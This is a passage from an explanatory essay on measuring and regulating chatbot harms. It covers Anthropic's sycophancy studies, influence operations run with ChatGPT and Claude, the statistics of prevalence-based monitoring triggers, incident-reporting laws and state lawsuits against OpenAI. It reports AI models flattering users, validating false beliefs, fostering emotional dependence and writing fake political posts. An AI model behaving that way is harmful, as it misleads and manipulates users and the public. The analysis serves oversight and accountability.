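The classifier's accuracy is difficult to judge. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. For false beliefs, moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. A classifier that rated one in five moderate cases as severe would roughly double the measured rate of severe cases and could still meet that standard. The study also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so it provides no evidence about people who use Claude to manipulate others.

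Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Those who appeared to have acted on false beliefs were also more satisfied than average, while those who regretted an action were less satisfied. A company that waits for complaints will therefore tend to miss the people whose beliefs have changed most.

These patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 across more than 500,000 rated conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, its users, or the kinds of conversations people chose to rate.

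A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), applied monitoring to a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against its answers and 9% when they didn't.

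Anthropic turned the patterns of pushback into training exercises. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when continuing relationship conversations that had previously gone wrong. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the exercises. It also concedes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

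### How investigators judge the reach of influence operations

Investigators of influence operations start with accounts and then try to find the audience. OpenAI judged the reach of the five operations in its May 2024 report with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, devised in 2020. A category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. Operations in higher categories spread to other communities and platforms, then to the mainstream press and to celebrities. A category 6 operation provokes a government response or another concrete action, or itself calls for violence. OpenAI rated none of the five above category 2.

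In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and posts about topics including the US presidential election. Most of the posts OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and it put this operation in category 2 as well.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided when they should like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. The operator seemed to prefer long-lasting relationships to sudden attention, and that strategy would get a low rating on a scale based on spread, even if it worked.

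These reports are good evidence that the operations caught by investigators had small audiences. Skilled operators are harder to catch, and those who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no records with an AI company.

### What a prevalence trigger would look like

A company could commit in advance to act when monitoring shows that a problem has become too common. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 300,000, show signs of harmful emotional reliance. The company sets a trigger at 0.2%, or 400,000 people. If the estimate exceeds that level two weeks in a row, the company must restore the previous model unless it can find a harmless explanation for the increase.

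With a random sample of a million users a week, the margin of sampling error would be less than 0.01 percentage points. The classifier's mistakes would matter far more, for example if it caught 90% of the people who have the problem but wrongly flagged 1% of those who don't.

| | Starting point | Real problem doubles | Classifier gets slightly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the problem | 300,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
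| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Correctly flagged | 270,000 | 540,000 | 270,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,997,000 | 1,994,000 | 2,396,000 |
| Total flagged | 2,267,000 | 2,534,000 | 2,666,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 21% | 10% |

At baseline, nearly nine out of ten flags are wrong, because people without the problem far outnumber those with it. A small rise in false alarms therefore increases the total number of flags more than a doubling of the real problem does. A new slang term or a popular role-playing game could cause such a rise.

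Reviewers can correct for this by checking a sample of flagged users. With a sample of 2,000, they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 1.4 percentage points, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.13% and 0.17%. That is precise enough for the trigger, provided the reviewers agree on what they are looking for. Confirming that the classifier catches 90% of cases is much harder. Only about one unflagged user in 6,600 would have the problem, so reviewers would have to read very many ordinary conversations to find the cases it missed.

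The company also has to choose whether to act when the rate passes a fixed level or when it rises too quickly. A rule that reacts when the rate is a third above its average for the previous four weeks would catch a sudden failure like the GPT-4o update. It would miss a rise of 3% a week, which more than quadruples the rate in a year but keeps it within about 8% of the recent average. A fixed level would catch the slow rise, but someone has to decide how many dependent users are acceptable.

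Neither rule shows that the chatbot caused the change. The rate could rise because of a recession, or because a rival closed and its loneliest users moved over. A company can partly solve this by keeping a random 1% of users on the older model for a while. If emotional reliance rises only among the other users, the new model is the likely cause. OpenAI had such a comparison before the GPT-4o release, but used it to find out which version people liked. This method compares two models, so it can't measure the effect of using a chatbot at all.

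Outsiders would have to trust the company's figures. The Anthropic researchers published their classifier's instructions, which other companies can use, but nobody outside Anthropic can run them on the same conversations. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions are improving. But a company could also change a definition to bring a rate below its trigger. An independent auditor could guard against that by applying the old and new definitions to the same sample, though this would give another organization access to intimate conversations.

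A trigger also reacts only after people have been exposed. If the true rate rose to 0.25%, an extra 200,000 people would be affected each week while the company waited for a second result and investigated. Restoring the old model would help those who were still becoming dependent, but it would not repair a marriage that someone had ended on the chatbot's advice or change a vote in an election held during those weeks.

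### What companies must report

The main legal duties require developers to report individual incidents rather than rates of harm. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Because a catastrophe under the law must come from a single incident, most manipulation of the public falls outside these duties.

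The EU has a lower threshold. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, including a single death or serious harm to one person's health, even when the model contributed only indirectly. Under the code of practice, a company must send a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could have to be reported. But the company would first have to learn of the death and connect it to its model, which might happen only when a family sued.

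Even if they had been in force at the time, neither law would clearly have required a report on the GPT-4o update. Hundreds of millions of people had access to a model that encouraged impulsive decisions, but there would have been no reportable incident unless someone linked the model to a death or serious harm.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots comes closer to measuring prevalence. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in danger or because an operator got better at detecting them, so regulators would also need to know how many users each operator has and how it detects a crisis.

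### Whether courts can attribute the harm

Lawsuits test attribution more directly, because a plaintiff has to connect a company's conduct to a legal wrong. Florida filed the first state case in June, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14. California followed in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

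Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and damaging critical thinking. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent.

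*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the states' suits are primarily consumer protection cases, which may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. This avoids much of the problem of attribution, because a state can often win such a case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. New Mexico used this approach against Meta. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge added $567 million in other relief.

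Arizona's complaint addresses manipulation more directly. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI, among other things, of deceiving consumers by hiding its use of sycophancy and humanlike behavior to foster dependence. Companies now have a legal reason not to study such effects. If Arizona's theory succeeds, they will also have a reason to disclose what they know.

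A victory for the states might reveal little about manipulation, because the suits also cover children's data, app-store age ratings and the Hugging Face breach, and a jury could find against OpenAI on any of these. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. It is also likely to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis.

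The last of these defenses matters most in private suits, where plaintiffs usually have to show that the chatbot caused their own injury. Fortune (2025) reported on the seven November 2025 cases, which claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. Plaintiffs in such cases can have an advantage that someone who blames years of advertising lacks, because a chat log records exactly what the product told the person and when. A jury must still decide what the person would have done without the chatbot.

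Statistics may not help an individual plaintiff much. In a civil case, the plaintiff must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of breakdowns in some group from 100 to 120. It caused 20 of them, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only 1 in 6. If all 120 people sued with only this evidence, they could all lose. Some American courts therefore look for evidence that a product at least doubled the risk, and a small effect on many people will not meet that standard. A detailed chat log could make one person's case much stronger than the average.

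Public nuisance, which California and Arkansas allege, fits diffuse harm better because it concerns damage to a whole community. Ten California cities and counties used it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. In 2017, an appeals court upheld much of their victory, although they had not shown which company's paint was in which house. Inspectors could, however, detect the lead on the walls. Courts elsewhere have been more reluctant, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against an opioid maker.

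Legal proceedings may also give outsiders evidence from monitoring that would otherwise stay inside the company. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on matters including how it keeps users engaged and handles sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Such records could show whether the company knew of a risk and what it did about it.

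Political manipulation is largely missing from these cases. A voter misled by a chatbot may never find out, and usually has no loss to claim in court, unlike someone who has lost a relative or their savings.
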